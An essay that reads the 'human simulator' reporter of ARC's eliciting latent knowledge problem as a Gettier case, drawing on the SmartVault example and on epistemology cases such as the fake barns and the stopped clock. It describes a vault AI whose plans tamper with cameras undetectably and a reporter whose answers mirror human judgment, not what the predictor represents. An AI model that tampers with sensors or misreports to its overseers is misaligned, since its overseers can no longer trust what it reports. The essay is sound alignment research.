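# The human simulator in eliciting latent knowledge as a Gettier case

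## The vault, its two reporters and Gettier's problem

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a trained AI model to report what it internally represents about the world, including facts that its human trainers cannot check. The knowledge is latent because it shapes the model's output without appearing in it. Christiano, Cotra and Xu set out the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021) for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a group that looks for ways to train powerful AI systems safely. Their standard example is a vault whose security camera may not show what is in the room. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), a paper on training language models under oversight of varying quality, still uses their contrast between a "direct translator" and a "human simulator".

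The Gettier problem comes from epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge. A well-known proposal is that knowing something means believing it, being right, and having good reasons for the belief. In 1963 the American philosopher Edmund Gettier described people who meet all three conditions but are right only by luck. Most philosophers deny that such people have knowledge, and many have since looked for a further condition that would rule out such luck.

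The two problems overlap in a kind of model that ARC worried about, which answers questions by working out what a human would say. Its answers are correct whenever the human's would be, including when the human would be correct by accident. Are those accidental successes Gettier cases, and would the conditions that epistemologists have proposed distinguish such a model from an honest one? Both answers depend on details of the vault.

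### The SmartVault

The SmartVault is a building that holds a diamond. It has a camera, many other sensors, and a large number of actuators that can combine in complicated ways to stop even a sophisticated robbery. The owner can watch the room through the camera but cannot operate the actuators well enough to protect the diamond, so they build an AI system to operate them.

That system is built around a predictor, which takes the camera's observations so far and a plan (a sequence of actions that the vault could take) and forecasts what the camera will show if the vault carries out the plan. Many plans are too complicated for a person to follow, but a person can still watch the predicted video and judge whether the outcome looks good. The developers train another model to predict those human judgments, then search for a plan whose predicted video gets a high rating. Christiano and colleagues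 ask the reader to imagine a brute-force search. A practical system would use a cleverer method, but they think the difficulty would be the same.

The search selects plans by the footage they produce. A plan that stops the thief produces a video of a diamond on a pedestal, and so does a plan that swaps the diamond for a convincing fake or puts a false picture in front of the lens. If the evaluators cannot follow the plan, they rate these videos equally. This can happen without any intent to deceive. A wide enough search will find some plans that work by tampering, which means interfering with the sensors or the scene so that things look other than they are, and the ratings do not filter those plans out.

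Christiano and colleagues think it is worth installing more cameras, perhaps including cameras that watch each other, but they don't want to rely on them. Extra sensors may stop helping once the AI's plans become sophisticated enough, and ARC wants methods that would work even in the worst case. They also think it would be dangerous if the owner had to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI. A human inspector would be another sensor with the same weakness, since a capable enough AI could incapacitate the inspector and write the inspection report itself.

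Their preferred remedy is to extract from the predictor the information that the evaluators lack. Suppose that a plan will leave a false picture in front of the camera, and that the predictor correctly forecasts the footage that follows. The forecast can hardly be accurate by chance. The predictor's computation must contain values that reflect the tampering, because once the picture is in place, the footage depends on it and not on the room.

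To do this, the developers add a reporter, which takes the predictor's state (the internal values it computes while making its forecast) and answers questions in human language. The reporter is a second output "head" on the same network, so it shares all the computation used to work out what is happening. If it answers honestly when someone asks "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?", the evaluators can reject a bad plan without understanding how the trick works.

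The developers must train the reporter on questions with reliable answers. They can supply these answers only for easy situations, because human labellers would often be wrong about hard ones. Christiano and colleagues imagine a weak AI operating the actuators, so that people can tell everything that happened from the video and the plan. This AI may sometimes try to tamper with a sensor, but only so crudely that anyone would notice. The developers train the reporter on these examples and hope that it will answer honestly when a stronger AI produces plans that nobody can follow.

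The hope is reasonable, and the authors say they found it plausible at first, because the predictor already understands the situation and putting that understanding into words may be the most natural way to answer. They still reject the method, because they reject any proposal that could fail in even one coherent situation, however unlikely. In their test, one researcher plays a "builder", who proposes a training method, and another plays a "breaker", who describes a situation in which the method would produce a bad reporter. The argument that follows is therefore about what training could produce, not how often it would.

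### Two functions of the same state

To make the possible failure exact, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor works by inference in a Bayes net. A Bayes net is a probabilistic model in the form of a diagram. Each node is a variable, which may be as coarse as "Is the diamond in the room?" or as fine as the voltage on a wire. An arrow from one node to another means that the second variable depends on the first, and for every node the model gives the probability of each value, given the values of the nodes with arrows into it (its parents). Multiplying these together yields the probability of any complete state of affairs:

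P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

It is easy to run such a model forwards by drawing values for the nodes at the top and working down. Inference works backwards, fixing some nodes at their observed values and computing how probable the possible values of all the others are. This can be very hard because it means finding the best explanation of what was observed.

In ARC's test case, the predictor fixes the nodes for the early footage and the plan, computes the joint probabilities of everything else, and outputs the part about the later footage. If the forecast shows a diamond because a robber is going to rig the camera, those joint probabilities have to reflect the robber's action. The human labellers also have a Bayes net, with different nodes. They see the early footage, the plan and the later footage, and infer the most plausible values for their own nodes.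 They then answer a question using the nodes that bear on it, and this answer is the human verdict.

No large neural network is a tidy Bayes net, as *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* acknowledges. It argues that the tidy case is still possible, that a messier predictor would probably do something similar some of the time, and that it would be odd for a sound method to fail in the simple case but succeed in the complicated one.

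Two quite different reporters can use the same predictor state. In the last step of answering, someone reads the answer off the human nodes.

The direct translator applies a function f that turns values of the predictor's nodes into values of the human's nodes:

D(s) = q(f(s))

In an example from Christiano and colleagues, a human may have one node for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor may instead have a node for every point in space, each recording what is at that point. A simple procedure then translates between them by searching the points for the diamond and setting the human node to the region that contains it, without using how the room looks on camera.

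The human simulator uses much less of s. Let e be the function that extracts the early footage, the plan and the predicted later footage, and let I be the inference that a human would perform on seeing them:

H(s) = q(I(e(s)))

Both reporters end by filling in the human's nodes and reading off an answer. The authors describe the translator as filling the nodes with what the human *should* believe, and the simulator as filling them with what the human *would* believe. In the formulas, e gives the same result for any two predictor states that agree on the footage and the plan, so H must give the same answer for both, however else the states differ. If the plans differ in a way that means nothing to a human, I discards that difference too. The values that record a hidden fake can therefore be fully available in s without affecting H.

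D reports what the predictor's state supports, so its answer is honest in the sense that matters for ELK, but the predictor can be mistaken about the world, and then the honest answer is false. Christiano and colleagues also admit that they have no precise way to specify the function f and no general argument that it exists. They suppose that the predictor's net corresponds somehow to reality, since its forecasts come true, and that the human's net does too. The function f would combine these correspondences, going from the predictor's nodes to the world and then to the human's nodes. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of the work, described learning this mapping between an AI's model of the world and a human's as the core difficulty.

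"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" gives no formal definition of "knowledge". It uses an informal checklist for deciding when a model has given a bad answer despite knowing better. The checklist includes the conditions that the question concerns something definite in the outside world, that some feature of the model's computation correlates robustly with that thing, that this correlation causes the model's good performance, and that the model's output would have served it worse if its answer had been true. The report does not present these as necessary conditions, and it argues that research can proceed without settling what knowledge is, because the present counterexamples are clear-cut. That seems right for those cases. If a predictor forecasts footage of a fake diamond because its plan installs one, there is little room for debate about whether it represents the fake. But the checklist covers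 only wrong answers. It does not cover a reporter that gives the right answer by the wrong method, which is hard to catch because it makes no mistakes on the questions that anyone can check.

### Four states of the vault

In a small model of the situation, the camera is either intact or tampered with, and the diamond is either present or gone. "Tampering" here means only tampering that a human cannot detect from the video and the plan, since both reporters flag anything cruder. Suppose also that the predictor is right about everything, so that the translator's honest answers are true. The question put to both reporters is whether the diamond is in the room. The last column gives an invented frequency for each state once the vault is in use.

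| State | Camera | Diamond | Video shows a diamond | Direct translator | Human simulator | Share of cases in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intact | Present | Yes | Yes | Yes | 90% |
| 2 | Intact | Gone | No | No | No | 5% |
| 3 | Tampered with | Gone | Yes | No | Yes | 4% |
| 4 | Tampered with | Present | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1% |

A thief who rigs a camera usually takes the diamond, so State 4 needs an explanation of why the diamond is still there. Christiano and colleagues supply most of one in a counterexample they use for another purpose. Their robber first rigs the camera so that it will always show the diamond in place, and only then decides whether to steal it, doing so only if the theft can stay undetected. If that robber attempts the theft but fails because the inner door holds, the screen shows a false picture of the diamond on its pedestal while the real diamond is still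 there.

Training covers only states 1 and 2, because those are the states that humans can label with confidence. In both, the two reporters give the same answers, and the answers match the labels. The reporters therefore have the same loss, the number that measures a model's errors during training. As a result, the data don't steer gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model step by step to reduce the loss, towards either reporter. More examples from states 1 and 2 would not change this. Which reporter training produces depends on other influences, such as a tendency towards functions that are simple or quick to compute. If the labels contain mistakes, the problem is worse, because a reporter that copies human judgment also copies the mistakes and so fits the data better.

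In use, the two reporters differ in accuracy. The translator is right in all four states, while the simulator is right in states 1, 2 and 4, which with these frequencies is 90 + 5 + 1 = 96 percent of the time. That figure is misleading because the reporter exists to deal with tampering. Tampering makes up 5 percent of cases, and the simulator is right in only a fifth of those, and then only because the robber failed.

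Checking the reporters in use might not reveal this. Suppose an auditor watches the video and studies the plan in a hundred representative cases, then compares each reporter's answer with their own conclusion. The simulator agrees with the auditor in all hundred, because it computes what such a person would conclude. The translator, which is the honest reporter, disagrees in the four cases of state 3, and the auditor counts these as errors.

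The human verdict fails in state 3 because the evidence is misleading, and it would fail even if the auditor reasoned carefully. In 95 of the hundred cases the video shows a diamond, and in 91 of those 95 the diamond is there. Someone who knew these frequencies exactly, and had only the video to go on, would put the probability of a diamond at about 96 percent and would be right to answer yes.

The frequencies in the table are illustrative, and a real search could easily make them worse. The more plans the search considers, and the better it is at finding ones that look good, the less reason there is to expect state 3 to stay at 4 percent. The simulator's column is identical to the video's, so rejecting every plan to which the simulator answers no removes exactly the plans whose footage already looked bad. Adding the simulator therefore prevents no more tampering than checking the video does.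 Rejecting plans to which the translator answers no removes state 3.

The two reporters can also be asked whether the video shows what is actually happening in the room. The translator answers yes in states 1 and 2 and no in states 3 and 4. The simulator answers yes in all four, because undetectable tampering, by definition, would not change a human's mind. So in state 4 the simulator is right that the diamond is there but wrong about the camera on which that answer is based.

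### Justified true belief

Philosophers who study knowledge are familiar with cases in which a correct answer rests on respectable evidence that has a hidden fault. They usually start with the justified-true-belief analysis, on which a person S knows a proposition p if and only if p is true, S believes that p, and S is justified in believing that p.

The truth condition reflects the thought that nobody can know what is false. People do say they "knew" a candidate would win who then lost, but most philosophers take that as exaggeration. The belief condition requires something close to being sure. The justification condition is meant to exclude lucky guesses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of a man who flips a coin and, for no reason, confidently believes that it will land tails. It does land tails, so his belief was true, but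 he did not know it. Knowledge requires a suitable connection between belief and truth, which justification was supposed to provide.

Gettier was answering recent attempts to define knowledge, although textbooks have often presented this definition as the settled view from Plato until 1963. Verhaegh (2025), in *Justified True Belief*, examined nine English-language epistemology textbooks from 1899 to 1959 and found that they rarely tried to define knowledge. Many philosophers of the time held that knowing and believing are different in kind, which would mean that knowledge could not be belief that meets further conditions. Verhaegh traces the search for a definition to British debates of the 1940s and 1950s. In 1947, for instance, A. J. Ayer proposed an analysis that combined certain dispositions of the knower with the truth of the proposition and good evidence for it.

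The counterexamples in Gettier's (1963) *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* rely on only two assumptions about justification. First, a person can be justified in believing something false, because good evidence is sometimes misleading. Second, someone who is justified in believing p, correctly deduces q from p, and accepts q for that reason is also justified in believing q.

In Gettier's first case, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get it, because the company's president has assured him of this, and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket, because Smith has just counted them. Smith deduces that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job, and he too has ten coins in his pocket, though he has never counted them. His belief is true and justified, but he holds it because of the coins in Jones's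 pocket, which are not the coins that make it true.

Gettier concluded that the three conditions are not sufficient for knowledge. He did not deny that they are necessary, and he offered no replacement. In the now standard sense, a Gettier case is one in which a belief is well supported but true by luck, so most philosophers deny that it is knowledge. Such cases are older than his paper. Around 770, the Indian philosopher Dharmottara described travellers who think they see water. They are looking at a mirage, but when they reach the place they find water under a rock.

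The verdict that Smith does not know is a judgment about how to apply the word "know", and some researchers have doubted that it is widely shared. Several experiments appeared to show that people without philosophical training, and people outside the West, often credit characters in Gettier cases with knowledge. The philosopher John Turri argues that both groups agree that the character does not know when experimenters probe effectively. If he is right, we can learn from these cases about the ordinary concept of knowledge, not just about the habits of philosophers.

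### A stopped clock and a county of false barns

The case closest to the vault involves an instrument, a clock that stopped at 9:12 the previous evening. Someone glances at it and comes to believe that it is 9:12. The belief is true, but only because the person happened to look at the right moment. In *knowing what knowing is* (Cambridge University Press, 2018), Stephen Hetherington takes the example from Bertrand Russell's *Human Knowledge* (1948) and treats it as a forerunner of Gettier's puzzle.

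Russell (1959) returned to the clock in *My Philosophical Development*, where he called it the stock example of a true belief that is not knowledge. He used it to show that true belief alone is not enough for knowledge, a more modest point than Gettier's, and left the nature of knowledge aside as too large a subject for the chapter. Only one more detail is needed to make the clock a counterexample to the view that knowledge is justified true belief. If the clock has kept excellent time for years, the person has every reason to trust it. The belief is then justified as well as true, but the person still does not know what time it is.

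Smith went wrong by reasoning from a false premise. The person who reads the stopped clock may infer nothing and simply believe what it shows. (One could argue that they assume the clock is running, but how much such hidden assumptions can explain is disputed.) The fault is in the clock, whose hands no longer track the time and would have been in the same position at ten o'clock or at noon. Someone can also make an instrument fail deliberately. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021) contains a Gettier case in which an adversary sends false images of civilians to a soldier in a tank, while real civilians happen to be walking past the same building.

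Goldman (1976), in *Discrimination and Perceptual Knowledge*, described a case in which the instrument also works properly. Henry is driving through the countryside with his young son and naming things they see, such as a cow, a tractor, a silo and a barn. His eyesight is excellent, the barn is in full view, and he has time to look closely. Nearly everyone would say he knows that it is a barn. Goldman then adds that Henry has just entered a district full of papier-mâché facsimiles of barns, which are fronts with nothing behind them, so well made that travellers always take them for barns. Henry has not come across one yet, and the barn he is looking at is real. But if a facsimile had stood in the same spot, he would have called that a barn too. Goldman says that when we learn this, we are strongly inclined to take back the claim that he knows.

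The addition changes nothing about Henry, his evidence or the barn. If he was justified before, he still is, so on the justified-true-belief analysis he knows in both cases or in neither. Goldman pointed out that his own earlier theory failed in the same way. In 1967 he had required a causal connection between the fact and the belief, and Henry meets that requirement because the barn causes his belief through ordinary sight. Smith's luck came from a false step in his reasoning, the clock-reader's from a broken device, and Henry's from the nearby places where the same look would have misled him. A condition designed for one of these cases may therefore miss another, as many proposed conditions have.

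### What a further condition has to do

Justification was already meant to exclude luck, and the reason it fails is fairly well understood. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck* explains that most contemporary philosophers accept that justification can be fallible, meaning that good evidence makes a belief probable without guaranteeing it. Good evidence is therefore occasionally misleading, and very occasionally a belief supported by misleading evidence turns out to be true for an unrelated reason. Requiring evidence that guarantees truth would remove the luck, but almost nothing that anyone believes about the outside world has such strong support, so almost nobody would know anything about it.

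Many philosophers have therefore kept the three conditions and looked for a fourth, an approach that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy abbreviates as "JTB+X". The X is an anti-luck condition, meant to exclude beliefs that are well supported but true only by luck. A condition that is too weak still counts the stopped clock or the barn as knowledge, while one that is too strong excludes cases that everyone counts as knowledge, such as reading the time from a clock that works.

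Goldman's response to the barns shows how such a condition works and where it tends to run into trouble. He proposed that a person knows that p only if the person can discriminate the actual situation from any *relevant* possible situation in which p is false. Henry cannot tell a barn from a facsimile from the road. This does not matter in ordinary country, where a facsimile is not a relevant possibility, but in the district full of facsimiles it is, so Henry does not know that he is seeing a barn. The verdict therefore depends almost entirely on which possibilities count as relevant. Goldman asked whether a facsimile would be a relevant possibility if the only ones were in Sweden, or if a single one had once stood in Sweden and none existed now. He gave no rule for deciding. He was attracted to the view that the meaning of "know" does not settle the matter and that the answer shifts with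 what a speaker has in mind, but he officially left the question open.

Philosophers have proposed many other conditions since 1963, and no analysis of knowledge has won wide acceptance. But a condition that fails as a definition of knowledge could still be useful for ELK. A definition has to classify every possible case correctly, while a condition for the vault only has to distinguish D from H, two functions that take the same predictor state and give the same answer to every question in the training set.

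## Are the simulator's correct answers Gettier cases?

Goldman designed his condition to exclude beliefs that are true by luck, and so did most of the philosophers who proposed others. Such conditions can only help with the human simulator if its correct answers are lucky in the relevant sense. No published work appears to compare the simulator with Gettier cases, so the argument that its correct answers belong among them is a reconstruction from the two literatures. It concerns one answer at a time, such as "Yes, the diamond is in the room", and has four premises:

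1. The answer is true.
2. The answer has the usual support, because the reporter has been right on every question that anyone could check.
3. The human verdict fixes the answer. For a given video and plan, the reporter gives the same answer whatever else the predictor's state contains, including whatever represents the diamond.
4. In this case, the human verdict agrees with the facts only by coincidence.

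If all four are true, the answer is correct and well supported but correct by luck, which is the pattern of a Gettier case.

A perfect record is an ordinary reason to trust an instrument, and a belief justified only by such a record can be a Gettier case. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells an example from a 1967 paper by Brian Skyrms. Pete knows that Sure-Fire matches have always lit when struck and that he is holding one, so he believes it will light. The match is defective and friction cannot ignite it, but a burst of "Q-radiation" sets it alight just as he strikes it. Pete's belief and the evidence for it were true, yet he did not know that the match would light. An owner who trusts the simulator because it has never been wrong is in the same position whenever an answer is right for a reason unconnected with that record.

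The owner has this support only until they hear ARC's argument that an honest reporter and a human simulator would earn the same record. They then have a reason to doubt that the record supports answers about hidden tampering. Their trust may then be unjustified, and an unjustified belief that happens to be true is a lucky guess. The Gettier argument therefore applies to an owner who takes the record at face value, as most people would with a clock.

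The premise about the human verdict describes only how the reporter works, so a simulator with no aims would still satisfy it. The forum post *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* says the simulator's fault is that it works out answers for itself, much as a human would, when it should look them up in the predictor. The post warns against thinking of the simulator as a reporter that wants to look good to humans.

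The premise also allows the predictor's representation of the diamond to affect the simulator's answer, but only through the predicted footage. When the camera is intact, the predictor forecasts footage of a diamond because it represents a diamond in the room, and the simulator bases its answer on that footage. Tampering breaks this connection, so the argument needs a separate premise about coincidence.

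### The vault, state by state

To tell whether the verdict matches the facts by coincidence, one can ask why the simulator gave that verdict, why the diamond is or is not in the room, and whether either explanation involves the other.

| State | Simulator's answer | Why the human verdict is what it is | Why the diamond is there or gone | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | The camera films the diamond | Nobody has taken it | Correct, no coincidence |
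| 2 | No | The camera films an empty pedestal | A thief has taken it | Correct, no coincidence |
| 3 | Yes | The screen shows a false picture | A thief has taken it | Wrong |
| 4 | Yes | The screen shows a false picture | The inner door held | Correct by coincidence |

State 4 satisfies all four premises. The verdict is "yes" because a robber rigged the camera, while the diamond is still there because a door was strong enough to protect it. The picture and the diamond's presence do not explain each other.

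It is arguably no accident that the picture shows a diamond, since the robber presumably copied what was in the room. The stopped clock's hands likewise point to 9:12 because it was 9:12 when the clock stopped. But the owner wants to know where the diamond is now, and the person looking at the clock wants to know what time it is now. Neither can find this out from a connection to how things stood earlier.

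In state 1 the answer is true and well supported, and the human's verdict determines it, but it is not true by coincidence. The human says yes because the video shows a diamond, and the video shows a diamond because there is one. This is like reading the time from a working clock. State 2 is similar, except that the pedestal is empty. With the frequencies assumed earlier, 91 of every hundred cases produce a correct "yes", and 90 of those are in state 1. So on a strict reading of the argument, one case in a hundred is a Gettier case.

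In state 3 the owner loses the diamond, but this is not a Gettier case, because a Gettier case requires a true belief and the answer is false. State 4 does no immediate harm, but it can mislead the owner later. If they open the vault and find the diamond, they will count the answer as another success for the reporter, even though the method that produced it has just failed.

### Who holds the belief?

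The published case most similar to state 4 is that of the soldier and the false images in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*. The soldier forms a belief, but a reporter only turns internal values into text, and it is controversial whether such a system believes anything. If it does not, then strictly speaking it cannot have a justified true belief.

The simplest reply is that the owner has the belief. In state 4 the owner hears "yes", believes it, has the reporter's record as a reason to believe it, and is right by luck. This is a Gettier case on any view of machine minds. The reporter plays the role of the clock.

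The idea can also apply directly to the reporter, because success by luck does not require a belief. Ernest Sosa's theory of knowledge treats believing as a kind of performance, like shooting an arrow. Duncan Pritchard, who credits Sosa with the general idea of knowledge as an achievement, gives an example in *Achievements, Luck and Value* (2010). An archer shoots skilfully at a target. A freak gust of wind blows the arrow off course, and another blows it back. The arrow hits the target, but not because of the archer's skill. In a note, Pritchard describes this as a variant of a Gettier example outside epistemology. State 4 has the same structure, except that the second accident affects the target instead of the arrow. The rigged camera makes the answer unreliable, but the inner door keeps the diamond where the reporter says it is.

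Several recent papers assess AI outputs in this way without first deciding whether AI systems have beliefs. *The Polite Liar* (2025) treats a model's announcement of a Tuesday delivery, made without access to tracking data, as an unjustified assertion, whatever the model's mental state. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) applies terms such as "grounded" to language models according to measurable properties of their output. When the models could observe little of what determined their results, he found that the rate of effective actions exceeded the rate of correct explanations by 31 percentage points, and he discusses these successes as a form of epistemic luck. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) represent an AI's beliefs as a causal model of its environment and take no position on whether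 it has a mind. They count an answer as honest if this causal model makes it the most probable one.

However, state 4 looks less like Gettier's cases if we treat the predictor and the reporter together as the believer. Smith did not know how many coins were in his own pocket, whereas the predictor, by assumption, represents both the false picture and the real diamond. The combined system has an excellent reason to answer yes but answers yes for a worse one. A detective is in a similar position if he has conclusive evidence against the butler but accuses him out of dislike. The basing relation is epistemologists' term for the connection between a belief and the reasons for which someone holds it, and Chacón Sartori wants the standard for AI systems to include a proper basing relation.

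Both descriptions of state 4 are right, but they apply to different parties. The owner has only the answer and the record, and is in a Gettier case. The system has the relevant information but does not base its answer on it. The second description is closer to the problem ELK is meant to solve, since the aim is to get at information already in the predictor.

### Luck that intervenes and luck in the surroundings

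Some luck is compatible with knowledge. Church's *The Gettier Problem* describes several harmless kinds that Pritchard identified in his 2005 book *Epistemic Luck*. For instance, a man who happens to walk past his employer's door and overhears that he is about to lose his job is lucky to have this evidence, but he still knows it. Luck is harmful when the belief is true only by luck, given how the person formed it. Pritchard divides this kind into intervening luck and environmental luck.

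Intervening luck comes between a person's support for a belief and the truth of that belief. In an example from Pritchard's *Anti-Luck Virtue Epistemology* (2012), Roddy sees what looks like a sheep in a field and believes that there is a sheep in the field. He is looking at a sheep-shaped object, but a real sheep is hidden behind it. Pritchard says that in cases like this there is "a kind of fissure between ability and fact". Church describes the same pattern as double luck, in which bad luck undermines the person's reasons and good luck then makes the belief true.

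State 4 fits this description closely. The rigged camera is the bad luck, and the strong door is the good luck. In Roddy's case, the hidden sheep corresponds to the real diamond, and the object in front of it corresponds to the false picture.

With environmental luck, nothing comes between the support and the truth, but the same method would have failed in many nearby cases. In another version of the archery example, there is no wind and Archie hits his chosen target, but unknown to him, a forcefield protects every other target he could have picked. The standard example from epistemology is Henry's real barn among the facsimiles.

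State 1 could be a case of this kind. The camera works and the diamond is there, but the search might easily have settled on another plan with equally good footage and no diamond. How easily depends on how common such plans are. With the frequencies assumed earlier, 4 of every 95 "yes" answers are false, a far smaller share than that of facsimiles in Henry's district. Philosophers disagree about how many alternative situations must make a true belief false for it to count as lucky. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mark Heller requires only one of the relevant alternatives, while Pritchard's 2005 account requires most of the nearby ones in which the person forms the belief in the same way. If the frequencies are a fair guide to which alternatives are nearby, the belief in state 1 is lucky on Heller's account but not on Pritchard's.

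Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, applies this kind of reasoning to a Covid detector that works well except that it mistakes SARS, another respiratory disease, for Covid. Where SARS is very rare, a doctor can learn from the detector that a patient has Covid. In a hospital with many SARS patients, the doctor cannot, even when the patient really does have Covid, because the patient could easily have been one with SARS. Vandenburgh suggests that a possibility counts as nearby once its probability passes some threshold. Likewise, he holds that the possibility of an adversary fooling the algorithm matters only if the algorithm is used where such attacks are likely enough.

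The SmartVault is that sort of place even without an adversary, because its own search can find plans that involve tampering. As the search gets stronger, state 1 becomes more like Henry's situation, even though the camera, the diamond and the reporter stay the same in the cases where all is well.

Luck affects only the simulator's "yes" answers, which are the ones that lead the owner to approve a plan. In the four-state model, undetectable tampering always leaves a diamond on the screen, so an empty pedestal on the screen means an empty pedestal in the room. A "no" from the simulator is therefore as trustworthy as a "no" from the translator.

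### Does Henry know after all?

Many people think Henry knows, which is a problem for anyone who calls state 1 a Gettier case on the basis of the false barns. Pritchard denies that Henry knows and includes the barns among his Gettier-style cases. Church also denies that Henry knows, but he counts only intervening luck as Gettier luck. Murata (2024), in *Epistemic luck in Goldman cases*, argues that environmental luck does not undermine knowledge in the way that intervening luck does. William Lycan also rejects the usual verdict that Henry doesn't know, and specialists in epistemology tended to attribute knowledge when experimenters gave them similar cases.

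Members of the public also tend to attribute knowledge in such cases. In *Epistemic Intuitions in Fake-Barn Thought Experiments*, Colaço, Buckwalter and colleagues surveyed 234 people in streets and parks in New Jersey and New York. Participants read about Gerald, who is driving through an area where a tornado has destroyed most of the buildings. The townspeople have put up façades that look exactly like houses from the road, so that tourists will keep coming. Gerald points to a cow and then to one of the few real houses. Some participants rated whether he knew he had seen a cow, and others whether he knew he had seen a house, on a scale from 0 ("Doesn't Know") to 6 ("Knows").

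The researchers kept the 169 participants who had correctly answered that Gerald thought he saw the animal or building and really did see it. The average rating was 5.05 for the cow and 4.11 for the house when Gerald had not yet passed any façades, and 5.19 and 4.51 when he had passed many. Participants were somewhat less willing to say that he knew about the house, but on average they still said he did. The number of façades he had passed made no detectable difference. Age did make a difference, as participants aged 30 or under gave the house an average of 4.89, almost the same as the cow, while those over 30 gave it 3.64, which was not reliably above the midpoint.

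Turri, in *Knowledge Judgments in “Gettier” Cases*, concludes more broadly from experimental work of this kind that philosophers have applied the name "Gettier case" to a great variety of examples, some of them obvious cases of ignorance and others obvious cases of knowledge. That is a good reason not to infer anything about state 1 from the label alone. If Henry knows that he is looking at a barn, then the owner probably knows in state 1 that the diamond is there, and state 4 is the only Gettier case of the four.

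This would matter more if the owner had only one question to ask. The participants in New Jersey and New York were judging one man looking at one house, but the owner asks about every plan the search proposes and relies on the same method each time. Even if today's "yes" counts as knowledge, the same method can still approve a plan tomorrow that replaces the diamond with a false picture, and the owner will have no warning that anything has changed. Whether Henry knows therefore affects how we classify state 1, but not how safe the simulator is to use.

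### A record without failures

Another way to apply Gettier's idea, which does not depend on Henry, is to look for luck in the reporter's whole record. The simulator follows the human verdict, and its record is perfect because the verdict matched the facts in every training case. On this structural reading, the fault is already present in states 1 and 2, even though nothing is wrong with any individual answer there.

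Friedl and colleagues proved a theorem that supports part of this. They describe an "evaluation simulator", which gives the answer that the evaluator, human or otherwise, believes to be true. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some outside it, any training strategy that is indifferent between agents that perform equally well in training may produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

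*Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026) argues that common frameworks for AI agents blur the difference between what the system has observed and what it has generated, so statements come to be treated as knowledge even though their justification has no connection to what makes them true. It calls this "an architectural form of the Gettier problem". The paper is about the design of agents that use tools, but the comparison shows that a design, and not just a particular belief, can have a Gettier-like fault.

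The structural reading has a weakness, though. In the training that Christiano and colleagues describe, the trainers choose the cases so that the human verdict will be correct, so it seems odd to call the simulator lucky when the verdict is correct.

This objection is sound for training, where the record of correct answers is not luck under either of two definitions. Some philosophers define luck as something outside a person's control, and the trainers controlled which cases went into the training set. Others define it by how easily things could have gone otherwise, and the verdict could not easily have been wrong within the training set.

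But an absence of luck does not guarantee knowledge, as another of Pritchard's examples shows. Temp judges the temperature of a room by looking at a thermometer. The thermometer is broken and its reading drifts at random, but someone hidden in the room adjusts the heating so that the temperature matches the reading whenever Temp looks. Temp is always right, and not by accident. Pritchard still denies that Temp knows the temperature, because the temperature is following the thermometer rather than the other way around. In Pritchard's view, Temp's success does not come from his own ability.

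The trainers play a role like that of the hidden helper. The helper changes the room to match the instrument's reading, while the trainers leave out cases that the simulator would get wrong. In both situations, a perfect record is weak evidence that the instrument or simulator would be accurate without this help.

The trainers' help also ends when training does. Once the vault is in use, nobody is choosing plans that humans can judge, and the search may well be choosing plans that they cannot. A correct "yes" then depends on whether the camera happens to be intact or, if it is not, on whether the door happens to hold. The structural reading should therefore be corrected to say that the record itself is not lucky, but gives no evidence about cases in which the verdict differs from the facts. Luck enters when the owner relies on the record in those cases.

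### Right answers for the right reasons

Vandenburgh argues that a good record is not enough for trust, even if an algorithm stays accurate. He starts from a Covid detector studied by other researchers. Its developers took chest x-rays of healthy patients from one collection and of Covid patients from another, and the detector learned to tell them apart partly by differences between the collections, such as the amount of space above the patient's shoulders. He supposes that such a detector is nevertheless reliable in practice. According to computational reliabilism, which he opposes, a hospital may then trust it, because most of the beliefs doctors form by using it will be true.

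Vandenburgh argues against this by starting from what trust involves. To trust an algorithm is to accept its output as true without inquiring further, and to act on it. Many philosophers hold that we should believe something or act on it in this way only if we know it. Knowing something requires being right for the right reason, and the position of a patient's shoulders is not a reason to diagnose Covid. He concludes that an algorithm is trustworthy only if its users are in a position to know that its outputs are correct.

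Vandenburgh notices a difference between the detector and a stopped clock. Looking at clocks is a good way to tell the time, and bad luck in the surroundings spoils it on a particular occasion, whereas the detector's method itself depends on luck. He therefore compares the detector to a belief based purely on statistics. Suppose that a bus has caused a crash, and the only evidence against the Blue Bus company is that it runs 80 percent of the city's buses. The company was probably responsible, but we would not stop investigating, and a court should not make it pay. That figure is about buses in general and has no direct connection with this crash.

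His comparison fits the simulator's accuracy well. If 2 percent of patients have a disease, a detector that never finds it will be right 98 percent of the time because most patients are healthy. The simulator is right 96 percent of the time for a similar reason, since tampering is rare in the assumed frequencies.

The comparison with the x-rays is less exact, because footage of a diamond is usually good evidence of a diamond, while space above the shoulders is unrelated to Covid. In state 1 the simulator relies on the same evidence that any sensible person would use. Its fault is that its answer does not depend on the much better evidence available in the predictor's state. To be correct for the right reason, a reporter's answer must therefore depend on the predictor's representation of the fact in question, not just on a relevant feature of the input. Vandenburgh's argument does not specify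 what kind of dependence this would be.

A reliabilist could accept all of this and still say that strange reasoning matters only when it makes an algorithm less accurate in practice. This is a serious reply for a Covid detector, because a hospital can run another test on its patients and count the detector's mistakes. The owner of the SmartVault has no such test for hidden tampering, so they cannot measure the simulator's accuracy in the cases that matter. They would have to look at how the reporter arrives at its answers.

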